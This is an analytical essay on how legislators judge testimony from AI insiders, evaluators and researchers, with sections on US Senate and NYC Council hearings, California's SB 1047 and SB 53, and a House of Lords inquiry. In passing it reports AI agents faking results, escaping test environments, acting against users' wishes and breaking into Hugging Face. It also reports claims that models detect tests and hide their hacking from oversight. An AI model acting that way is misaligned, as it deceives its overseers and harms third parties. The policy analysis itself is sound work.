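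Loss of control is a harder case than any of these. Gut bacteriology existed before anyone spliced a gene, so a committee that thought of the right question could have found someone to answer it. Senators in 1969 had more trouble because computing was not yet an established science. No established field studies how people lose control of machines that pursue goals. Independent evaluators are beginning to build one, and they may be where software specialists were in the 1960s, with real knowledge and little standing. But many people with little standing are wrong, so a legislator can't tell from status alone which of them have real knowledge.

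The reassurance about K12 also depended on it being a single strain that changed little while people tested it. Frontier models change too quickly for that, and a finding that one is harmless may be weak evidence that its successor is. Parnas's problem is closer to that of AI, because tests cover only the conditions tested, and nobody can safely stage the catastrophe to see whether the safeguards hold.

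The government had more control over the technologies in the earlier disputes than it has over AI. The Pentagon was buying the Safeguard missile defence system, and former officials could criticise it because they had seen the secret evidence. The NIH could impose safety rules on recombinant DNA research without a new law because it paid for much of that research. AI companies raise most of their money privately and hold much of the evidence themselves.

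Three chosen cases can't show how often legislators listen to the wrong field. Historians tend to write about disputes in which a neglected specialist turned out to be right, not hearings where the obvious experts gave the right answer. Some cases also point the other way. Researchers at tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, for example, knew about the harm early. The missing field is also easy to name once the outcome is known, but a senator looking for it in 1969 might have picked meteorology.

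A fair count of how often legislatures relied on the right experts would have to select hearings without regard to how the disputes turned out. A researcher could draw hearings on new technologies at random, perhaps from the 74,082 hearings that Ban and colleagues collected, and record which fields the witnesses came from and which fields specialists at the time thought were missing, before looking up what went wrong. Nobody seems to have done this. The count would cover only technologies whose dangers have had time to appear, so many AI hearings could not be included yet.

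## What can people who have worked inside AI companies tell a legislature?

AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own models, and legislators have questioned people who have worked there to try to obtain it. Three hearings, two in the US Senate and one before the New York City Council, relied heavily on such witnesses. At each, the witnesses reported what they had seen, including working practices, incidents and test results. They also forecast what AI would do next.

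When someone who has worked at an AI company describes what happened there, a legislature can check the account by requesting logs or emails and questioning other people who were present. An oath also discourages lying, because a witness who knowingly misstates a fact risks prosecution, while a sincere forecast that turns out wrong is not a crime. People who have worked at AI companies have had better access to facts than senators have. They may also be better forecasters, but their access alone doesn't prove it.

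### What only the companies can measure

Some facts about AI can be learned only from inside the companies. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its AI agents finish research tasks without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded 46 per cent of the time in October, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

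These figures matter to legislators because several witnesses fear that AI companies will automate AI research and then lose track of what their systems are doing. To produce the figures, OpenAI needed to know what its researchers had asked the agents to do and whether the results were good enough to use. An academic can test a released model on a public benchmark but can't observe that information.

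OpenAI counted tasks that its staff had chosen to hand to agents, and people usually learn which tasks an agent is good at, so some of the rise could reflect better delegation. The figures could also understate the agents' progress if researchers came to trust them with harder work. A committee could settle this by asking for the success rate on a fixed set of tasks.

OpenAI published the estimate by choice. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* points out that disclosure rules do not cover most information of this kind, so companies release it in a limited way or not at all. Former employees can fill part of the gap, but their knowledge quickly goes out of date. A researcher who left OpenAI in March 2026, for example, would remember agents that succeeded about half as often as those of October.

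### "Insiders' Perspectives", September 2024

On 17 September 2024 Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee questioned four witnesses about what they had learned inside the industry. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) lists them as Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Margaret Mitchell, William Saunders and David Evan Harris. Toner had sat on OpenAI's board, Saunders had been on its technical staff, Mitchell had been a research scientist at Google and Harris had worked at Meta.

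Saunders had the most direct experience of building frontier models. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he described his three years at OpenAI and reported that, for long periods, weak security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models. He had that access himself, and investigators could have checked his account against the company's records of who could open which files.

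Saunders's example of a dangerous ability relied less on inside knowledge. According to The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*, he told senators about a new OpenAI system that could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He had resigned that February, and any witness could have cited the finding, because OpenAI had published it five days before the hearing in its safety report on the model o1.

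Saunders also forecast that companies could build artificial general intelligence in as little as three years. If nobody has built it by September 2027, when that period ends, the forecast will still be hard to judge, because he said only that it was possible.

Toner told senators that the companies took the goal of artificial general intelligence much more seriously than the public realised. A board member is well placed to know this, and it is useful to a legislator who assumes that the companies' talk about that goal is marketing. Her testimony is weaker evidence that people inside the companies are right. Colleagues who see the same test results and hold the same company's shares do not form their views independently, so, as Goldman's calculation showed, agreement among ten of them is little more evidence than the belief of one.

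Toner was also only partly an insider. Her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), from a later hearing on Chinese theft of technology, describes seven years of research at CSET and a board term from 2021 to 2023. A director sees how executives deal with the board but doesn't train models. At the 2024 hearing, she called the science of measuring AI risk extremely immature, which is a good reason to be cautious about any precise forecast.

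*Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety* quotes Harris saying that companies call for regulation while their lobbyists arrive "with the goal of killing or hobbling" every AI bill. Senators could check this claim against their own records of meetings with lobbyists.

The official labels left out some of the witnesses' connections. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) presents Mitchell as a former Google scientist. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an account by someone who attended, adds that she was by then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's business depends on developers sharing models openly, so it had a stake in any rules about open models.

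According to the same account, the witnesses insisted that it was not too late to act, which contradicts the idea of inevitability that Leach found senators repeating at the earlier hearings in the series. Hawley and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, were among the senators who asked questions, and both later co-sponsored a bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

### The September 2026 hearing: former staff beside evaluators

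Hawley's subcommittee met on 30 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Kokotajlo was the only one of its five witnesses who had worked for a company that trains frontier models. Ohm spoke about liability and Gaudette about industrial systems, subjects on which a former AI researcher has little to add.

Altman did not attend the Wednesday hearing. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the company had been invited only the Friday before, and that it had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. But at a private meeting no other witness can contradict the company, and the public can't check afterwards what it told the legislators.

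Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, so much of what he told senators about 2026 was second-hand. To show how far researchers now depend on AI, he quoted Dan Selsam, a prominent OpenAI researcher, who had written that he could "barely look at raw code anymore". This is good evidence of current practice, but it came from Selsam, whom the subcommittee could have asked to testify.

Kokotajlo's own contribution was an argument that companies will get worse at noticing when their models pursue the wrong goals. He gave three reasons:

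- Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so their good behaviour in a test will soon say almost nothing about their behaviour elsewhere.
- Researchers have been able to follow a model's reasoning by reading the steps it writes out, and they are losing that ability.
- Models are becoming so good at hacking that they might hide the evidence of what they have done.

The conclusion is a forecast, but other people can examine each reason for it today. Hobbhahn, one of the evaluators beside Kokotajlo, had evidence on the second reason. Liu reports that Gallego asked him how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer interpret, and he answered, "Minus 12 months". The year before, researchers studying an OpenAI model had found reasoning that was partly not in English and that they couldn't fully understand.

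A former employee usually knows one or two AI companies, while an evaluator can compare several and describe a test precisely enough for someone else to repeat it. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told senators that policymakers need reliable information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems". His organisation, METR, has recorded 44 cases in which the big AI companies' agents faked results, escaped from a test environment or did things their users had not wanted, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

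But evaluators see mainly what the companies agree to show them. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the July incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review such investigations, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Former employees may know about things evaluators don't know to ask for, such as a check the company skipped or a warning a manager ignored.

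Evaluators also use the companies' numbers. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, argued that AI is outrunning the means of controlling it. As evidence, he cited Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models. The number may be right, but a senator who heard it from an independent evaluator could easily have mistaken it for an independent measurement.

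In their reported remarks, the senators disagreed about what to do but did not dispute what the agents had done in July. Rick Scott, a Republican from Florida, argued repeatedly that the United States had to stay competitive because the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life. His Florida colleague Ashley Moody asked about transparency and incident reporting. The day before, AI executives had signed a set of safety commitments at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding". Kim replied that voluntary promises would not be enough.

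Blumenthal urged support for another of Hawley's bills, under which the Department of Energy would test advanced AI and assess the risk of incidents, including loss of control. Hawley first introduced the bill in 2025, so these witnesses can't have inspired it, but it would give the government some evidence that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill or a former employee's memory.

### New York City, October 2026

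Five days later the New York City Council held a hearing on ten AI bills. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that it was the first hearing of all 51 members since 2022. It lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to the index in BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026).

Stan (2026), in *'More likely than not that humanity loses control': NYC AI hearing*, reports that Coxon came voluntarily, while Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified remotely under subpoena. Kokotajlo is unlikely to have been reluctant, since he had just spoken to the Senate. The subpoenas may still have been useful to him and Turner, because confidentiality agreements usually make an exception for legally compelled testimony.

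Coxon gave the most up-to-date account, as he had resigned only the month before. He said that he had last worked at Anthropic on trying to "automate" himself, that AI now wrote most of the code at such companies, and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". Selsam's remark gives this some independent support.

Turner's report was the most specific. He had opposed a contract between Google and the Pentagon that, he told the council, did nothing to rule out "killer robots or mass spying". He wrote 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures and sent them to Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, and by Turner's account Google signed the contract before they had finished their review. Investigators could check each of these steps against emails and dates, but they concern how one company makes decisions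 and have little bearing on whether AI systems will escape human control.

The witnesses' forecasts are much harder to check. The table sets those from New York beside those from the two Senate hearings.

| Witness | Event | Stated chance | Stated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders, 2024 | Artificial general intelligence | "Could" happen | In as little as three years |
| Hobbhahn, 2026 | Fully automated AI researchers | "Could" happen | Within two years |
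| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Automation of the whole AI research process | About 50% | End of 2028 |
| Coxon, 2026 | Humanity loses control of AI | More likely than not | None |
| Turner, 2026 | AI takeover | Roughly one in three | None |

Only Kokotajlo gave an event, a probability and a date, so his is the only forecast people will be able to score unambiguously. His forecast is also about what companies will be able to do, the part of the problem closest to his old job. Coxon and Turner discussed the whole chain of events that leads to disaster, including how governments respond.

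Coxon thought that humanity would more likely than not lose control "on the current path", and added that this "could end in human extinction". His estimate applies only if nothing changes, and he gave no probability for extinction. A council member who concluded that he had put the chance of extinction above 50 per cent would have misunderstood him.

The companies' answers were less definite. Stan (2026) reports in *'These firms owe it to the public': NYC Council subpoenas SpaceXAI* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had agreed to send witnesses to testify under oath. According to Chen (2026) in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, Anthropic's witness, Logan Graham, leads the team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, while the witnesses from OpenAI, Google and Meta work on policy.

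*AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked each of the insiders to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called the response "flippant at best".

Bourgon, a critic of the companies, had given nearly the same answer after Schumer's eighth forum. Menin had some reason to expect more from OpenAI, which has test results and incident records that Bourgon lacked. But a number from Dwyer would have been another undated forecast, and from someone with a commercial stake. Dwyer had also said that companies should not train a model unless they could make an extremely strong case that people could keep it under control. The council could have asked what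 such a case contains, who judges it, and whether OpenAI had written one for its latest model. Dwyer could have answered those questions with facts, under oath.

Jumaane Williams, New York City's elected public advocate, came closer to this. NYC Public Advocate (2026) reports that he asked the companies which guardrail they would resist hardest, and why. An answer or a refusal would be informative, whatever the company's motives. Williams was less careful when he cited a conversation he had with Claude about how far an AI might go to preserve itself. A chatbot can write fluently on that subject because people have written so much about it, and what it writes is poor evidence of what it would do.

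A subpoena can get a company to testify, but the company can still send someone who doesn't know the answers. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, sent nobody on 5 October despite a subpoena. It testified later that month under threat of further legal action, and BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* quotes Menin calling the testimony "simply unacceptable".

### What each witness stands to gain

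The company representatives had the most obvious self-interest. Their employers want customers, investors and tolerable rules, and the representatives' careers depend on protecting all three. That does not mean they were wrong, and Graham probably knew more than anyone else at the New York hearing about how dangerous Anthropic's current models were.

Current employees often own shares in their company, so they gain when its value rises. They may also have signed agreements that restrict what they can tell outsiders. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. Kokotajlo had refused, risking shares that The New York Times reported were worth about $1.7 million. His refusal shows that he sincerely wanted to speak, but it does not show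 that his claims are accurate.

Former employees also benefit from warning about AI. Few people had heard of Coxon before his resignation posts, and within a month he was a leading voice for regulation. Kokotajlo runs a nonprofit that publishes forecasts about AI, and he would lose standing if the danger came to look small. Old quarrels can also influence what former insiders say. Toner was one of the directors who voted to remove Altman in 2023, and Turner told the council that he had felt ashamed of Hassabis and of working at Google.

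Independent evaluators need AI companies to give them access, which could make them reluctant to criticise those companies. METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has depended on them for access to models. Apollo Research also has a commercial interest. Hobbhahn recommended stronger monitoring of AI systems to the Senate, and Apollo sells a monitoring product called Watcher. Evaluators have reason to favour laws that require evaluations, too.

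Professors also face these pressures. Leach lists funding for academic research among the ways companies influence debates about AI regulation, and academics who study the largest models often need a company's computers or its permission. In his answer on copyright at the 2023 hearing, Russell named someone who knew more, which is a better sign of reliability than a university post.

Every kind of witness has a stake, so a committee learns more by asking whether testimony serves the witness's interests than by looking for a witness who has none. Dwyer's admission that even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable is a commitment that a competitor or regulator could use against OpenAI. An evaluator's complaint about access is more believable if the evaluator names the company, which may take offence.

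### Tobacco, oil and the case for compelled disclosure

Tobacco is the best-known case of companies that knew more about their products than they told legislators. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, an American cigarette maker, wrote in an internal memo that nicotine is addictive. In April 1994 the heads of the seven largest tobacco companies in the United States swore to a House subcommittee that they believed it was not. The Justice Department investigated them for perjury but brought no charges. They had sworn only to what they believed, and it is very difficult to prove that someone lied about a belief.

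The subcommittee had called the right people and put them under oath, but it still failed to learn what the companies knew. That came out through documents. Merrell Williams, a paralegal, had secretly copied thousands of pages from Brown & Williamson's files. Jeffrey Wigand, the company's former head of research, testified in a lawsuit in 1995 despite a confidentiality agreement. Lawsuits by the states then forced the industry to release millions of pages.

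Scientists at the oil company Exxon, by contrast, made forecasts. Between 1977 and 2003 they projected how much fossil fuels would warm the planet, while the company often stressed in public how uncertain the science was. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the projections with later temperatures in *Science* in 2023 and judged 63 to 83 per cent of them accurate. But university and government scientists used much the same methods, and their projections were about as good. Exxon's forecasts deserved belief because of the method behind them, so outside forecasts made with the same method deserved equal belief.

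These cases are a strong argument for requiring AI companies to hand over records such as test results, incident logs and measurements of how much research their agents do. A legislature can't ask for a document it doesn't know exists, and a company has little reason to mention it. The experts Common Dreams quotes want a federal body that can investigate serious AI incidents and compel documents and testimony. Some of the material could help attackers, and Noahpinion accepts that companies should give the most sensitive parts only to the government.

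But while cigarette companies denied that their product was dangerous, several heads of AI companies have publicly warned about theirs. Compelled disclosure is therefore less likely to uncover a secret belief in danger than to show whether a company's tests and safeguards match its public statements. The tobacco and oil cases are also famous because the hidden files were damning, so they don't show how often such files contain nothing of interest.

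The tobacco comparison doesn't support a former employee's forecast of catastrophe. Williams and Wigand mattered because they had documents and first-hand knowledge of research. Resigning shows that an employee was worried enough to leave, but it doesn't make their estimate of the probability accurate.

Resignations also distort the sample of opinion that legislators hear. Suppose 5 per cent of a company's researchers think that AI will probably escape human control, and only people in this group resign in protest. A committee that invites three of those who resigned will hear unanimous alarm, just as it would if 60 per cent of the researchers held that view. Company representatives distort the sample the other way, because executives choose them.

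### The employees who stayed

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Unlike Coxon, most of the signatories had not resigned, so the letter is some evidence that concern extends well beyond the people who leave. But it is a poor measure of how common the concern is, because people who disagreed had nothing to sign and some who agreed may have held back for fear of their managers. A legislature would learn much more from an anonymous survey of all research staff.

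In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, summarises the letter's case in three steps: frontier AI companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would pose serious risks, and building the option to slow down is a good way to address those risks.

The signatories' experience bears mostly on the first step. They watch the agents work every day, and IFP found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation. OpenAI's figures, published in November, also suggest rapid progress, although the agents still failed on more than half of tasks lasting two to four hours. IFP considered it much less clear how far automation would speed up AI progress or what dangers it would bring. Those questions include how models behave when few people are watching, and how companies and governments react.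 The third step is a policy judgement, and knowing how to train a model helps little in judging whether China would agree to slow down.

IFP still favoured some preparation, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand badly designed measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. This reason would apply even if the employees had overestimated the danger.

Senior executives did not accept the idea of slowing down until September, days after Coxon's resignation posts spread. Izaguirre lists Amodei, Altman and Musk among those who agreed that AI development needed to slow. Coxon's posts may have had more effect than the letter from 1,100 engineers, but the letter may have made executives more receptive, and the July incident became public between the two. Kokotajlo proposed a test that doesn't require trusting the executives. He told the Senate that if companies really slow down,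 the measured trend in automating AI research will bend downwards.

### Protecting people who come forward

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. They work better for tobacco or fraud cases than for speculative AI risk, because a company can take a great risk with a new model without breaking any law. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, made this point in an open letter in June 2024. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that keep staff from speaking about risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and independent experts.

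The following month, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, that the company's agreements discouraged staff from going to federal authorities. Charles Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, took up the complaint in a letter to OpenAI. He also cited press reports that its safety team had rushed tests of the model GPT-4o to meet the company's own launch date.

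In May 2025 Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Hawley and Klobuchar co-sponsored. It would bar AI companies from punishing people who report lawbreaking, security weaknesses or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. The last category matters most for harms that have not yet happened. A failed safety test that managers ignored would probably count as specific, but Turner's one-in-three estimate alone probably would not. The bill would therefore protect people who report what they have observed much better than people who report forecasts, as does California's 2025 law on frontier models, which covers certain safety staff.

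The New York City Council is also considering a proposal to give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law. Rewards can tempt people to exaggerate, but whistleblowers would be paid only if the city proved a violation, so a frightening prediction alone would earn them nothing. Menin also invited current and former employees to come forward confidentially, which protects them but makes it harder for others to check what they say.

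None of these measures would have done much to address Turner's complaint about Google. By his account, the company signed a contract it was apparently free to sign, while its executives were still reading his objections.

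## How have lawmakers decided when leading researchers contradicted one another?

California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) divided leading AI researchers in 2024, though its whistleblower protections were among the less disputed parts. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill to reduce the chance that AI would help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether those models could cause such harm and put safeguards in place against it. They would also have had to be able to turn the models off (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

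Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill. Ng, Yann LeCun of Meta and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who helped start the modern boom in image recognition, opposed it. Lawmakers could not settle the matter by comparing credentials, because Hinton and Bengio had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with LeCun for the same body of work.

### California: the bill and the veto

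The two sides were mostly answering different questions. Hinton and Bengio argued that the danger was real and that the bill was a modest response. Li mainly objected that the bill would hurt universities, small firms and developers who share their models openly. Ng thought the law should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Only LeCun denied the danger outright. A legislator could consistently have believed Hinton about the risk and Li about the side effects, much as a senator in 1969 could have accepted that Minuteman was vulnerable and still rejected Safeguard.

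Li and Ng were also speaking partly outside their own research. Training image-recognition systems teaches little about how liability law affects small companies, though Li knew firsthand what university laboratories could afford. She had recently founded an AI company, World Labs, whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed the bill. The head of the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation sponsored the bill, had also co-founded a company that tests AI models, and gave up his stake after critics objected.

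The companies also disagreed about the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Musk supported it, and Anthropic concluded, after amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies urged the governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign it, some of them against their employers' position.

Anthropic had the most visible effect on the text. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for the results of poor safety practices rather than police the practices in advance. In August Wiener accepted several changes of this kind, including one that stopped the attorney general from suing over negligent practices before they had caused or threatened serious harm. This is unusually direct evidence of legislators acting on a witness's advice, but the advice was about how to enforce a law, and Anthropic's stake in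 that subject was as great as its expertise.

Both chambers of the legislature then passed the bill by large majorities. Its critics included members of Congress from Wiener's own party. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed" and cited Li as a leading authority. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that it focused on hypothetical dangers rather than demonstrable ones.

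Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. But he refused to accept a law "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also argued that targeting expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He further objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even basic uses of a large model.

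Wiener answered that the governor was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He had a point, because the danger of small models is a reason to cover more of them. The demand for evidence was harder to satisfy. A trajectory analysis presumably means measuring how abilities have changed from one model to the next and projecting the trend. Amodei had given the Senate roughly that in 2023, but it did not establish how many people would misuse the models.

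Wiener's evidence had a similar gap. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis. It named Hinton and Bengio as supporters but did not mention Li, Ng or LeCun. It also cited a survey in which 70 per cent of AI researchers wanted more priority for safety research. The survey shows widespread concern, but researchers who want more safety research do not necessarily support SB 1047.

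Newsom had also given a reason that had little to do with expertise. He opened his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Less than two weeks earlier, he had told a technology conference in San Francisco that he worried about the bill's chilling effect on the industry.

### The working group and the narrower law

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that Li and other researchers would help the state develop guardrails. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quoted his description of the first step, a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models. He chose Li to lead the panel with Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Most of the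 other contributors came from the leaders' institutions. Hinton and Bengio were not among the authors, so there was some reason to expect the panel to repeat Li's criticisms of SB 1047.

The group published a draft in March 2025, invited comments and released the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. It took no position on any particular bill, but its view of evidence was close to Wiener's. It argued that governments need not wait to observe a harm, because modelling, adversarial tests and experience with other industries can all count as evidence. For example, nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would do great damage. The group did not know whether those who feared the most extreme risks were right, but it reasoned that if they were, the consequences of inaction would be extremely severe.

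The recommendations were mostly about finding out more:

- Companies should publish information about their safety practices, security and tests before release.
- Outside researchers should be able to evaluate models without fear of legal action.
- The law should protect whistleblowers.
- The state should collect reports of harmful incidents.
- Rules about which companies to cover should be adjustable, and should not rely on computing power alone.

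Wiener's next bill, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), followed much of this advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after the veto. The table compares the final texts of the two bills.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; fullest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million |
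| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one | Write, follow and publish one |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| If a catastrophe happens | State can sue a developer that failed to take reasonable care | No new liability for the harm; fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law's own duties |

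The first row casts some doubt on Newsom's account of the veto. He had objected to a bill that targeted the largest models regardless of their use, but a year later he signed SB 53, which still selected models by the amount of computation used to train them. The working group had given him some justification, since it regarded computing power as a useful measure when combined with others. The real change was a lighter burden on companies. SB 53 dropped the duties that the industry had fought hardest, and Anthropic endorsed it before it passed.

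### The House of Lords and the three-year question

The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, faced the same disagreement among researchers, but had no bill to pass. In 2023 its Communications and Digital Committee began an inquiry into what large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would do over the next one to three years. Members heard 41 expert witnesses, read more than 900 pages of written evidence and visited Google. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, advised them. UK Parliament's page for the inquiry, *Large language models*, lists Google DeepMind and the German company Aleph Alpha among the witnesses, who also included officials, academics and copyright holders.

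The two professors who disagreed about catastrophic risk appeared together before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 19 September 2023. According to the transcript in *Large language models* (2023), the chair, Tina Stowell, asked Phil Blunsom and Russell whether language models posed a limited risk or an existential one, meaning a risk of human extinction. Blunsom, a professor at Oxford and chief scientist of Cohere, which sells language models, said the risk was limited. He added that he was speaking "as a researcher and professor".

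Russell said he would "not completely disagree" about the models of the day. He called them one piece of a puzzle whose biggest missing piece was the ability to make and carry out long-term plans in the real world. Some of his colleagues thought people might have only five years to work out what to do. Russell was more cautious but could not say with certainty that it would take more than 20 years. He described how AI systems talking to hundreds of millions of people might gradually turn countries against one another until they fought a nuclear war without knowing why. Lord Griffiths, a member of the committee, said, "It frightened the life out of me."

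In its February 2024 report, *Large language models and generative AI*, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee put near-term risks first: cheaper fraud and cyberattacks, disinformation, terrorist instructions and synthetic images of child abuse. It defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths in the UK, 2,000 casualties or £10 billion of damage, and judged one unlikely within three years, though not impossible. It said existential risk would almost certainly not materialise within three years and was highly likely not to within ten. The summary called wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated".

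In its judgement on catastrophe, the committee relied on what it called the majority of its evidence. The footnote cites the hearing with Blunsom and Russell, and written submissions from the Royal Academy of Engineering, the government's technology department, Microsoft, Google with Google DeepMind, and OpenAI. Three of the five submissions came from companies that build or sell the models. The judgement may still be right, and these companies knew their models best. But their agreement was not independent in Goldman's sense, and the committee elsewhere warned the government at length about capture by the same industry.

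The evidence on existential risk was thinner. Besides the two professors, the committee cited surveys of people in the industry, some of which gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2035. It also cited researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, who thought current AI abilities differed meaningfully from those needed to cause human extinction, and a Microsoft executive who expected AI safety to mature.

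The committee's wording obscured how much doubt remained. It described the overall likelihood of existential risk as a "remote chance" and said a disaster was "highly likely" not to happen within ten years. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "remote chance" means at most 5 per cent and "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 per cent, which would leave a 10 to 20 per cent chance of disaster in that period. If the peers meant these words in their official sense, the two statements conflict, and the higher figure is about as alarming as the one Hubinger gave in 2026. They may have meant "very unlikely" both times.

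The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, told the committee that there were no agreed warning signs of an AI catastrophe, which the committee called an "intelligence blind spot". It is hard to see how anyone could be confident in a ten-year forecast without such signs, and the committee did not base its policy on the forecast alone. It recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, calling it naïve to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms.

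In the government's reply of April 2024, Donelan (2024), the technology secretary, accepted that binding rules for the most powerful systems might become necessary but refused to rush into legislation "before we have a full understanding of the evidence on risks". In May, responding to the committee's worry that ministers depended on outside experts, Donelan (2024) pointed to the AI Safety Institute, a government body that had hired researchers from leading AI companies, and maintained that these hires had not compromised the government's impartiality.

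In a November 2024 debate recorded in Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024), Stowell said the committee's "overall assessment looks sound", though only nine months of its ten-year forecast had passed. Jim Knight, a Labour peer who had joined the committee after its inquiry, agreed that catastrophe was not imminent but wanted regulation anyway. He also admitted to "conscious incompetence" in the House, where most members left technology to a small group of "usual suspects".

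The three-year forecast ends in February 2027 and will probably hold, since no AI disaster on that scale has happened in the UK. But later events have weakened the reasoning behind it. The committee noted research suggesting that AI agents able to move around the internet and carry out sophisticated hacks did not yet exist, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Agents can also now complete many research tasks that would take a person hours, which is a step towards the planning that Russell had said was missing. Legislators today should treat the ten-year judgement as a view about the models of 2023.

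By January 2026 at least one peer was citing different authorities, from the state's own bodies. According to Westminster Brief, the peer asked ministers about superintelligent AI and quoted the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, on systems that might evade human control. The peer also quoted a warning from the AI Security Institute, the renamed safety institute, about irreversible loss of control. Russell had told the peers much the same in 2023.

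The committee's choice of period mattered more than the professors' disagreement. Russell and Blunsom nearly agreed over the three years the committee considered. If it had asked about 20 years, it would have had to choose between them, and its main ranking might have been different.

### The United States Senate, September 2026

In September 2026 the most prominent company leaders stopped contradicting the critics and agreed that AI development should slow. Congress was unlikely to see the experts come any closer to agreement, yet eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) found lawmakers divided both between and within the parties.

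Some of the division was about the facts. President Trump called talk of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", and Speaker Johnson thought the companies' fears were overstated. In a post linked in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He treated their arguing against their own interest as a reason for suspicion.

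Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, rejected the "hoax" label but still wanted industry to lead on regulation. He was probably sincere, since he was contradicting a president of his own party, though he was retiring and had less to lose.

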